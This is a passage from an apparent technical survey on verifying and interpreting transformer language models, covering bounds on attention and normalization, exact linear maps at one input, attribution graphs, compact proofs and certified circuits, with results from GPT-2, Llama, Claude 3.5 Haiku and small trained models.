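Finding the worst case is hard because a query and a key can vary together. Ataei proved that the problem is then NP-hard for tokens in boxes, even with only two tokens and fixed values. Each corner of a box corresponds to a list of plus and minus signs, which can describe a division of a graph's vertices into two groups. With suitable weights, the largest attention score determines the maximum cut, which is the greatest number of edges that can run between the two groups and is a classic NP-hard problem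 to compute. The difficulty comes from the number of components in each token vector, so the problem can be hard even for a very short text.

Approximate bounds can also be hard to compute. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range when the score between the two tokens varies by between 1.12 and 2. This worst-case result applies to boxes. For two tokens in balls centered at zero, again with fixed values, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves the general case for balls open.

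| What varies | Computing the worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores in a box, values fixed | exact, by sorting |
| Keys and values, query fixed | exact, in polynomial time |
| Every token, each from a list of candidates | exact, in polynomial time |
| Query and key in boxes | NP-hard |
| The same, with scores varying by 1.12 to 2 | not even approximable to within 1/200 of the range |

The method for a fixed query asks whether the output can reach some number λ. Since the output is a ratio of two sums, it reaches λ exactly when

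Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)·(vⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

With the query fixed, each term depends on only one token, so we can maximize the terms separately and then search for the largest λ that works.

For example, let one token have score 0 and value 0, and let another have score x and value 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. The first contributes −λ. The second contributes eˣ(1 − x − λ), which is largest at x = −λ, where it equals e^(−λ). The output can therefore reach λ only if e^(−λ) ≥ λ, so its maximum is 0.567. Bounding weight and value separately gives 1.462, the product of the largest weight, 0.731, and the largest value, 2, because it ignores that the second token's weight is large only when its value is small.

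Word substitutions are tractable for the same reason. If each of 20 tokens has ten candidates, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but one can set the query token to each of its ten candidates in turn and solve ten separate problems. This works for a head in the first layer but not in later layers, where the tokens no longer vary independently because each token vector depends on the other words.

### Tighter bounds for GPT-2's heads

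For the hard case, Ataei built a bound that accounts for how the products relate to each other. It assigns each product a variable and arranges the variables in a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. A semidefinite program, which optimizes over such matrices, then finds the best bound. In the example where q and k both equal x, the matrix has the rows (1, x) and (x, Y), where Y stands for x². The eigenvalue constraint implies Y ≥ x², so the lower bound is 0, which is exact. In the softmax part of the program, the lower bound on the exponential is exact and the upper bound is a chord.

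Ataei tested the bound on all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, using five short prompts. The perturbations were balls around the normalized token vectors, with a radius given as a percentage of each vector's length. The table shows the median error for heads that read five tokens, as a percentage of the range over which the output really moves. (With a varying query, the exact range is unknown, so a search for the most extreme outputs supplied it.)

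| What varies | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Keys and values | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Query as well | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Query as well | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The semidefinite bound was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The advantage was greatest when the query varied, as expected from the theory. More tuning didn't help α-CROWN on one prompt, where up to 500 steps of optimization changed the typical ratio between its error and that of the semidefinite bound by less than 0.1%.

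These results are for single heads. The perturbations are applied after normalization, so the bounds don't cover the normalization layer. They are also small compared with replacing a word, which normally changes its vector by much more than 1%. Even at 1%, GPT-2's scores vary so much that 94% of the cases fell in a range where every method had been loose on artificial heads. A head that provably attends almost entirely to one token would be easy to bound and useful for interpretability, but only two of the 6,480 cases had a token that provably outscored all the others.

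The semidefinite bound is also slow. It took a median of 22 seconds for a head reading five tokens, 115 seconds for nine and 382 seconds for thirteen, while CROWN took about 0.02 seconds. Ataei describes a version whose size grows linearly with the number of tokens but hasn't measured how much accuracy it loses.

In another experiment, Ataei examined a whole GPT-2 block together with the normalization that follows it. Ataei removed the linear part of the block's response to a change in one token and compared the true maximum of the remaining curved part with the sum of each operation's separate maximum. The sum was 33 to 722 times the true maximum, with a median of 140, and at the smaller radii CROWN's actual bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum. The sum is too large because the operations reach their worst cases at different inputs. When softmax is counted as a single operation, GELU and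 the products of attention weights and values account for 79–92% of the sum, so softmax contributes little here.

In one small test on a whole network, a three-layer sentiment model, Liu and colleagues compared tighter bounds on the products with tighter bounds on the softmax by how much each raised the proven margin between the right and wrong answers. Wei and colleagues' softmax bound raised it by 1.18%, BuFFeT by 0.46%, and the two together by 1.61%. A better softmax bound can therefore help more in practice, even though the products make the problem NP-hard.

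### Dividing by a scale that depends on the input

Step-by-step bounds work badly for normalization, even though it looks simpler than attention. A verifier has to bound the squares of the components, their mean, the square root, the reciprocal and a product. The reciprocal causes the most trouble, because a small lower bound on the square root leads to a very large upper bound on the output.

When RMSNorm is applied to two components, x₁ = t and x₂ = 1 − t, with t between −0.2 and 1.2, the mean of the squares is at least 1/4 because the components can't both be near zero. But each component's range contains zero, so the 2020 method uses 0 as the lower bound for each square. Tilted tangents would give the exact value of 1/4 in this example, but the method rules them out because they are negative over part of the range and could make the input of the square root invalid. With lower bounds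 of 0 and ε = 0.00001 as the constant that prevents division by zero, the upper bound on the reciprocal of the square root is about 316. The resulting bound on the first output is about 379, while the true maximum is 1.41.

The limit on the length of RMSNorm's output, √d for d components, prevents this explosion. It holds because the mean of the squares after normalization is m/(m + ε), where m is the mean before, and this is always below 1. No component can exceed the length of the whole vector, so before the gain

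|yᵢ| < √d

In the two-component example this gives √2, or 1.41, which matches the true maximum. LayerNorm's outputs also sum to zero before the gain and bias. Each output is then minus the sum of the others, so yᵢ² is at most d − 1 times the sum of their squares, which is less than d − yᵢ². Rearranging gives

|yᵢ| < √(d − 1)

For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768, the limit is 27.7.

The cap keeps the bounds finite but doesn't make them tight. It is the same for every input, so it doesn't measure how far a small perturbation moves the output. It also bounds each component separately, which allows all 768 components to reach 27.7 at once. Such a vector would be about 28 times longer than any vector LayerNorm can produce.

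Treating components separately also loosens the bound on the variance. Ataei points out that when the perturbation lies in a ball of radius ρ, the quadratic part of the variance is at most ρ²/d. Bounding each component's square separately gives (d − 1)ρ²/d, which is 767 times as large in GPT-2 Small. The separate bounds allow every component to move by almost ρ at once, but the ball limits the sum of their squared movements to ρ².

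In 2020, Shi and colleagues tested the effect of normalization by training three versions of a one-layer transformer on Yelp reviews. One used standard LayerNorm, one subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and one had no normalization.

| Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the answer | Radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
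| Standard LayerNorm | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| Mean only | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| None | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |

The distances differ between the versions, so the last column is the fairest comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation made the certificate several hundred times weaker but hardly affected accuracy. With two layers, the share for standard LayerNorm fell to 0.016%. The verifier produced certificates for standard LayerNorm, but they are too small to be useful.

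### What the benchmarks leave out

Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division from the models in their main experiments, and later benchmarks made similar changes. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and use batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales each component using statistics from a batch of examples during training, but it uses fixed constants afterwards, so it becomes a linear map that verifiers handle without error. By contrast, GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters and computes a new scale for every token.

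BuFFeT's models are larger than those in the competition but are simplified in much the same ways. All ten use ReLU in the feed-forward layers, and the eight standard ones, which have one to six layers, normalize without the variance. The models are also encoders that choose between two answers, so the proofs don't cover generated text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector may contain few vectors of real words, which means much of a certificate may cover changes that no one could type.

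Changing the model is a legitimate way to make proofs possible. For example, some researchers replace softmax with the piecewise linear function sparsemax or remove the normalization layers from a trained model. But a certificate for a modified network doesn't apply to the original.

None of the tested transformers combines softmax attention, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, as most current open-weight language models do. The end-to-end certificates cover small classifiers, and their useful radii come from models that don't divide by a scale computed from the input. The GPT-2 results use the weights of a real language model, but they cover only one head, or one block and the normalization after it, and establish nothing about which word the model produces next.

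## Linear maps that are exact at one input

No verifier can yet bound a current language model's output over a set of texts, but for one text the whole model has an exact linear form, even with SwiGLU, softmax and RMSNorm. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computed this form for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Exactness is much easier to achieve at one input than over a region, and many different linear maps achieve it for the same text.

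### Freezing the nonlinear factors

Most nonlinear operations in a language model are products in which one factor is a linear function of the layer's input. Swish(x), for instance, is x times σ(x). Golden runs the model on a text, records the value of the other factor and treats it as a constant.

| Component | Frozen factor | Factor that still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | σ(x) | x |
| GELU | Φ(x), or its tanh version | x |
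| SwiGLU | Swish(Wx) | Vx |
| Attention | softmax weights | values |
| RMSNorm | 1/√(mean(x²) + ε) | x |

With these factors fixed, every layer is linear, and so is the whole chain. Let x₁ to x_k be the embeddings of the text's k tokens, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. The final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, is then

y = J₁x₁ + … + J_kx_k

with one matrix per token. Together, these matrices form the detached map. The name comes from a command in the programming library PyTorch that makes the software treat a quantity as constant when it computes derivatives. The method works for models without bias vectors, which includes many open-weight models, because a bias adds a constant that the matrices would miss.

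Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, OLMo 2 and a few other models. In 64-bit arithmetic, the detached map reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of true derivatives, did not come close. Computing the detached map of a three-billion-parameter Llama took about ten seconds for a text of eight tokens, and every new text needs a new map.

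### What the matrices showed

Golden examined the matrices with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into terms. Each term measures how far the input points in one direction and returns a multiple of one output direction. One term dominated. The stable rank, which is the sum of the terms' squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, equals 1 when there is only one term. Across 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

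The directions often matched recognizable words. Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". Its main input directions lay close to the embeddings of "bridge", "Marin", "is" and some unrelated tokens, and its output directions matched possible next words such as "most" and "first". In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only" instead, the directions were unintelligible in early layers. By layer 25 of 40 they matched words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" became prominent later.

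These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Consider the matrices

Jᵢ = y xᵢᵀ / (k|xᵢ|²)

They also reproduce y exactly, because each one maps its own token's embedding to y/k. Each has a stable rank of 1, with its token's embedding as the input direction and the prediction as the output direction. Yet they can be built from the model's output without knowing how the model computed it. Any evidence the detached map provides about the computation must therefore come from its weaker terms, its progression through the layers, or experiments on other texts.

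In one such experiment, Golden took the matrices from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and blended their output into the model's activations on unrelated texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden sees this as confirmation that the matrices capture meaning, but adding a fixed "Bridge" vector may have much the same effect, because a matrix with one dominant term turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output direction. Comparing the two interventions would help to settle this.

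### Swish near one point

The limits of the detached map are already visible in a single Swish function. At x = 1, the frozen factor is σ(1) = 0.731, so the map multiplies by 0.731. The true derivative is

σ(x) + x·σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)) = 0.928

The second term comes from the change in σ(x), which freezing leaves out.

| x | Swish(x) | Tangent at x = 1 | Detached map from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
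| 1.05 | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.659 | 1.462 |

Halving a small step divides the tangent's error by four but the detached map's error only by two, so the detached map misses about a fifth of the change however small the step is. At x = −2, it even gets the direction of the change wrong, because its slope is 0.119 while Swish's is −0.091.

The true derivative, by contrast, predicts small changes well, but multiplying it by x = 1 gives 0.928 instead of the output, 0.731. This is why the ordinary Jacobian failed to reproduce the models' outputs. With ReLU, the slope for every positive x is 1, which is the derivative and also gives the right output when multiplied by x. In a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobian likewise reproduces the output throughout each linear region.

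Golden therefore calls the detached map "pointwise" linear and writes that it will be extremely different even a short distance from the input. Golden argues that this matters little for language models because their input token embeddings are isolated points. This is a fair answer to concerns about tiny perturbations, but replacing a word also moves the input to a new point with a new map. Covering a set of texts would require a map for every text, and running the model on each would take less computation.

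A guarantee requires bounds on the frozen factors. For x between 1 and 1.1, σ(x) lies between 0.731 and 0.751, so bounding Swish(x) between 0.731x and 0.751x is a sound relaxation. Doing the same for a whole model would require a range for every gate, attention weight and normalization scale, and such ranges are already difficult to compute with bound propagation.

### Several exact maps for the same output

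We can freeze either factor of a product. For example, a SwiGLU unit that computes Swish(x₁)·x₂ outputs 1.462 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.

| Frozen | Resulting map | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(x₁) | 0.731x₂ | 0 | 1.462 |
| σ(x₁) and x₂ | 1.462x₁ | 1.462 | 0 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.731x₁ + 0.366x₂ | 0.731 | 0.731 |

All three maps are exact at this input, and so is any other weighted average of the first two. Golden uses the first, which attributes none of the output to the gate. More generally, many different matrices can reproduce the output for one token of Llama 3.2 3B, because each matrix has about 9.4 million entries and reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 conditions on them.

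Several attribution methods use the average, which they call the half rule. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) explains why they need it. Its method freezes only σ(x₁), which leaves a product of two varying quantities, as in a bilinear layer. Multiplying each derivative by its input then gives each factor a share of 1.462, which is the full output, so the shares add up to twice the output. Halving them corrects this. *RelP* (2025) uses the rule to estimate how a model's output would change if one component took the value it has on a different text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the rule to gated layers in the same way.

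The half rule is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from what the unit does. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero removes the whole output, so each has an effect of 1.462. Two shares that add up to 1.462 can't represent both effects.

### Dividing an output among the words

Freezing is older than the detached map. Researchers had already used it in layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives every input a score such that the scores add up to the output. They call this property conservation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that the simplest scoring rule, derivative times input, violates it badly in transformers. For LayerNorm, they proved that

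sum of input scores = ε/(ε + variance) × sum of output scores

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, LayerNorm passes on only 0.001% of the total, because doubling its input hardly changes its output and the derivative in that direction is therefore almost zero. Freezing the scale restores the sum. Ali and colleagues also froze the attention weights, so a token gets no score for its influence through the query. In their experiments, the scores then nearly added up to the output, and they attribute the small gaps mainly to biases.

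Scores can add up to the correct total even if the wrong words get the high scores. To test the ranking, Ali and colleagues replaced every word with a blank token, restored the words from the highest score to the lowest and tracked the probability of the correct answer. On short film reviews, it averaged 0.908 with their method, 0.847 with derivative times input and 0.664 with a random order. Freezing only LayerNorm gave 0.907 and freezing only attention gave 0.855, so nearly all the improvement over derivative times input came from LayerNorm. Their full method beat every alternative on all nine datasets.

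Later work compared ways of treating attention. AttnLRP splits each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys instead of freezing the weights. ALTI-Logit freezes attention and normalization but doesn't trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers. All of these methods account for the whole output, apart from remainders treated as biases.

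*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested them on about 28,600 sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. Each sentence has at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random scores |
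|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 86.7% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% | 88.5% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 69.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 61.4% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on Llama, but Arras and colleagues could not explain why. What a method freezes therefore changes its explanation substantially, and the best choice for one model can be poor for another.

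### Attribution graphs

Relevance scores show which words mattered but not what the model did with them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used freezing to trace intermediate steps in a small 18-layer model and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the feed-forward layers with millions of features. In the largest transcoders, an average of only 88 features are active per token for the small model and 235 for Haiku, and many have a recognizable meaning. Replacing the 18-layer model's feed-forward layers with the largest transcoder left its top prediction unchanged on only half of the test prompts.

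For each prompt, they then built a corrected version that adds the transcoder's error at every layer as a constant and freezes the attention weights and normalization scales. On that prompt, the corrected version matches all of the original model's activations and outputs exactly, and each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the original model completes with "DAG", the graph has a path from each of the name's last three words through features for producing that word's first letter.

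The exact match depends heavily on the error terms. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would match perfectly, because the error terms would supply the whole output. Haiku's largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For one malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

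Ameisen and colleagues point out that matching activations don't prove matching mechanisms, so they also changed features and measured the results. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. When they made the same changes in both the corrected version and the original, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

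The size of the response diverged most, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. This is plausible, because doubling the input to RMSNorm leaves its output almost unchanged, while doubling the input to the frozen version doubles its output. They compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point. The comparison is somewhat generous, since a first-order Taylor approximation accurately predicts the effects of small input changes and a map with frozen factors generally doesn't.

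Researchers have since applied the same freezing to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it on Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it on a diffusion model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in such graphs are exact but leave out any influence on the attention patterns.

### Why the model attended where it did

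For some prompts, the omitted step is the most important one. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the option labelled B, but doesn't show how the model recognized that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

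Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues filled in part of the gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). If a query and a key are each written as a sum of features, a bias and an error term, their attention score expands into a sum over pairs of these terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) expands into four products. The pairwise terms add up to the score, at least in standard attention with the normalization scale frozen.

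In the "Aunt Sally" example, the largest terms suggested that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in those heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, they could change the model's answer by moving "correct answer" features from one option to another.

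The expansion explains the scores but not the softmax weights. A position can get a high weight because its own score is high or because the other scores are low. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but finding the competing positions that matter still takes manual inspection. Their method also uses features of the model's activations in place of a transcoder, so contributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear.

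Another difficulty is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces a related problem by training the model further until most attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the ordinary GPT-2.

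### The case for explaining one output

Defenders of these methods don't claim they provide guarantees. In an overview of circuit research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology. They consider it closer to natural science than to engineering because nobody designed the mechanisms inside a model. On this view, an attribution graph is a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by experiment. The "Aunt Sally" study did this, and the experiment confirmed its prediction.

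Exactness is useful even when it holds at only one input. When the contributions must add up to the output, whatever the explanation leaves out appears as an error term. Some questions are also about a single output, such as why a model gave a particular harmful answer.

Ali and colleagues used exact shares in this exploratory way to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" raised the ratings the most, while "Chan", "Castro" and "Saddam Hussein" were among those that lowered them the most. An auditor could check whether names affect ratings by swapping them in the reviews. One swap that changes a rating would prove that they can, but a proof that they never do would have to cover every possible review.

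## Proofs and certificates about circuits inside trained models

If a model is small enough, running it on every possible input can prove a claim about its behavior on all of them. Knowing how the model works can make such a proof much shorter. Researchers have also used verifiers to check that a circuit matches the whole model it comes from, and have tried to prove that an attention head keeps its role when the input changes slightly. Each approach is limited largely by which components it can handle exactly.

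### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention layer with a single head, and no feed-forward or normalization layers. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

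There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can find a model's accuracy by trying them all. This brute-force proof is exact but long, and each additional number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. A compact proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given any weights, returns a number no greater than the model's true accuracy. The other is the record of running that program on the actual weights. The record is by far the longer part, so the number of arithmetic operations is a good measure of the proof's length. A short proof can still be useless, since a program that always returns zero gives a valid bound for any model.

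The useful proofs lie between these extremes and rely on how the models work. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by 3.4. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention. The last number in the list supplies the query but hardly affects these scores, so the matrix of scores for all pairs of numbers is almost entirely one simple term, about 620 times as strong as the next.

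Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, one that checks a reduced set of inputs, and 100 shorter ones that combine shortcuts. The table shows four, with accuracy bounds averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Run a reduced set of inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
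| The same without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The reduced set of inputs saved a factor of about four million and lost less than five percentage points. Some shorter strategies did much worse, and the weakest proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

### Softmax without a relaxation

The second proof in the table handles softmax exactly. Fix the largest number and the last number, and pick a wrong answer c. The model prefers the right answer to c if a certain weighted average is negative, where the weights come from the softmax. Multiplying by the softmax's denominator, which is positive, turns this condition into

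Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)·dⱼ < 0

Here sⱼ is the attention score of the number at position j, and dⱼ is how much that number favours c over the right answer, including a fixed contribution from the last number. If we ignore the order of the list, each term depends on only one number. The sum for the list 40, 12, 7, 20 is therefore the average of the sums for 40, 12, 12, 20 and 40, 7, 7, 20. If both of those sums are negative, the original sum is too, and the model also gets the original list right.

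The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The number of such lists grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the lists are. Order has only a tiny effect in these models, so the proof assumes the worst order. The missing accuracy comes from such worst-case assumptions, and from counting a list as wrong whenever one of its simplified versions might be wrong.

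Ataei's exact method for a head with a fixed query separates the terms in the same way, and neither argument extends beyond the first layer.

### Errors that pile up

Shorter proofs have to bound parts of the model separately, so they don't account for how the parts vary together. Suppose y is between 0 and 63, one part contributes −y, and another contributes y plus a small amount that depends on something else. Minimizing each part separately gives a total of about −63, although the true total is never far from zero. The correction in the table, which doubled the proven accuracy, moves the average of the second part into the first before minimizing, so that the two y's cancel.

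Proving a model's accuracy by simplifying its weight matrices works when someone knows which parts cancel. The matrix of attention scores is a product of four weight matrices, and replacing the whole product with its strongest term causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues replaced each of the four matrices with its strongest term and bounded how the errors could combine, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large to prove anything about accuracy. They call this compounding "structureless errors".

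The problem arises because errors typically add up to much less than their worst-case total. A thousand errors of size 1 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 32, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for 1,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and they suggest estimating typical errors instead of proving worst-case bounds. The difficulty doesn't come from any particular activation function, so returning to ReLU wouldn't remove it.

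*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test whether explanations are accurate and simple, since a faithful explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. Results from the 151 models provide some support for this approach. Among proofs of equal length that replace the score matrix with one term, the bound was tighter for models in which that term dominated more. The relationship was moderate, explaining 41% of the variation for the strategy with the clearest trend. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the models.

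### Adding a feed-forward layer

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the approach to a feed-forward layer with 512 ReLU neurons. Their models add two numbers a and b and return the remainder after division by 59. The attention weights are fixed at 1/2, so the models use no softmax.

Earlier work had shown that such a model represents a as cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a few frequencies k, and likewise for b. Averaging the two representations gives waves in k(a + b)/2, and the feed-forward layer has to turn these into waves in k(a + b). Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so. Each neuron has its own phase φ, and its contribution to the score of answer c is roughly proportional to

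ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ)

The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so summing the neurons approximates an integral over φ, with each neuron acting like one rectangle in the estimate. That integral equals (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

This explanation leads to a provable error bound. Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, the widths and positions of the rectangles limit the error for all 3,481 pairs of inputs at once. Computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For the four frequencies in the main model, the proven bound on the error was 48–70% of the size of the correct signal, while the actual error was 3–5%. Of the 151 models with other seeds, 100 had the right structure in every neuron. Among these, the integral described 82% of the combinations of model and frequency well, with a median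 error bound of 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method. These bounds apply to the error of one layer, and an error of up to half the signal could still change the model's answer, so they don't prove that the model adds correctly.

The derivation also depends on ReLU. Averaging the two inputs produces an extra factor that depends on a − b, and Yip and colleagues move it outside the activation. This is valid because ReLU(rz) = r·ReLU(z) for every non-negative r. GELU and Swish don't have this property, so with either one the integral would change with a − b and the proof would need a new argument.

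Proofs like these take a lot of manual work for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes that a study of group operations by Wu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds from a more detailed explanation at the same proof length, but that someone still had to write each proof by hand. It outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The error of the reconstruction at layer l obeys

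errorₗ ≤ Kₗ · errorₗ₋₁ + new errorₗ

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can stretch a difference between two inputs. If every K were 3, an error in the first layer could grow about 59,000-fold over ten layers. Normalization makes this worse, because it divides by a standard deviation that can be close to zero.

The resulting bounds were informative for individual feed-forward layers but not for a whole model. Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature supplied on average 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by 20%. This training reduces the error that each layer adds, but the error is still multiplied by K.

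### Circuits that a verifier has checked

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its components, replace the values of all the others with zeros or averages, and see whether the output stays close to that of the full model. The replacement is called patching. They normally run this test on a sample of inputs, so the circuit may fail on inputs nearby. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to rule this out. They defined two kinds of robustness, both with a tolerance δ:

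- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's output for every input in a perturbation ball, with the other components patched to fixed values.
- A circuit is patching-robust if, for given inputs, its output stays within δ whatever values the other components take, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce those values.

To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues combine the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, feed both parts the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the two parts get different inputs, and the full network supplies the patched values. A greedy search starts with all components and removes each one that the circuit can lose without breaking the guarantee.

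They tested this on four small ReLU networks that process images to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) or traffic signs, or to help steer a taxiing aircraft. The table compares the input-robust circuits with those the same search finds when it checks only sampled inputs. Each row averages at least 100 searches, each covering three images.

| Task | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time to certify |
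|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| Taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction, yet they are only 2–26% larger than the sampled ones, most of which weren't robust. The sampled searches took less than half a second on average, but they didn't look for counterexamples. A search that attacked each candidate circuit might have removed much of the difference in robustness without a proof.

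The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were patching-robust. But a circuit guaranteed to match the network can still be hard to understand. The certified circuit for CIFAR-10 kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so it was only slightly simpler than the full network.

### When a circuit is as small as possible

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality. Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1, and six components:

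- A = x₂
- B = C = x₁
- D = E = x₁ XOR x₂
- F = 0

XOR returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six components with XOR, and its output always equals x₂.

| Kind of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | A, F |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | A, B, C |
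| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | B, D |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | A |

Local minimality can mislead. For example, the circuit with components A, B and C fails if we remove only B or only C, but still works if we remove both.

The greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network violates this condition because A works alone but fails when B is added. Hadad and colleagues proved that requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees the condition under two assumptions. The first is that the patching region includes all the inputs in question. The second is that any mixture of activations from two inputs in that region could also come from a single input in it. Ordinary networks rarely satisfy the second assumption. For example, if one neuron computes ReLU(x)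 and another computes ReLU(−x), no single input activates both, but mixing activations from a positive and a negative input can.

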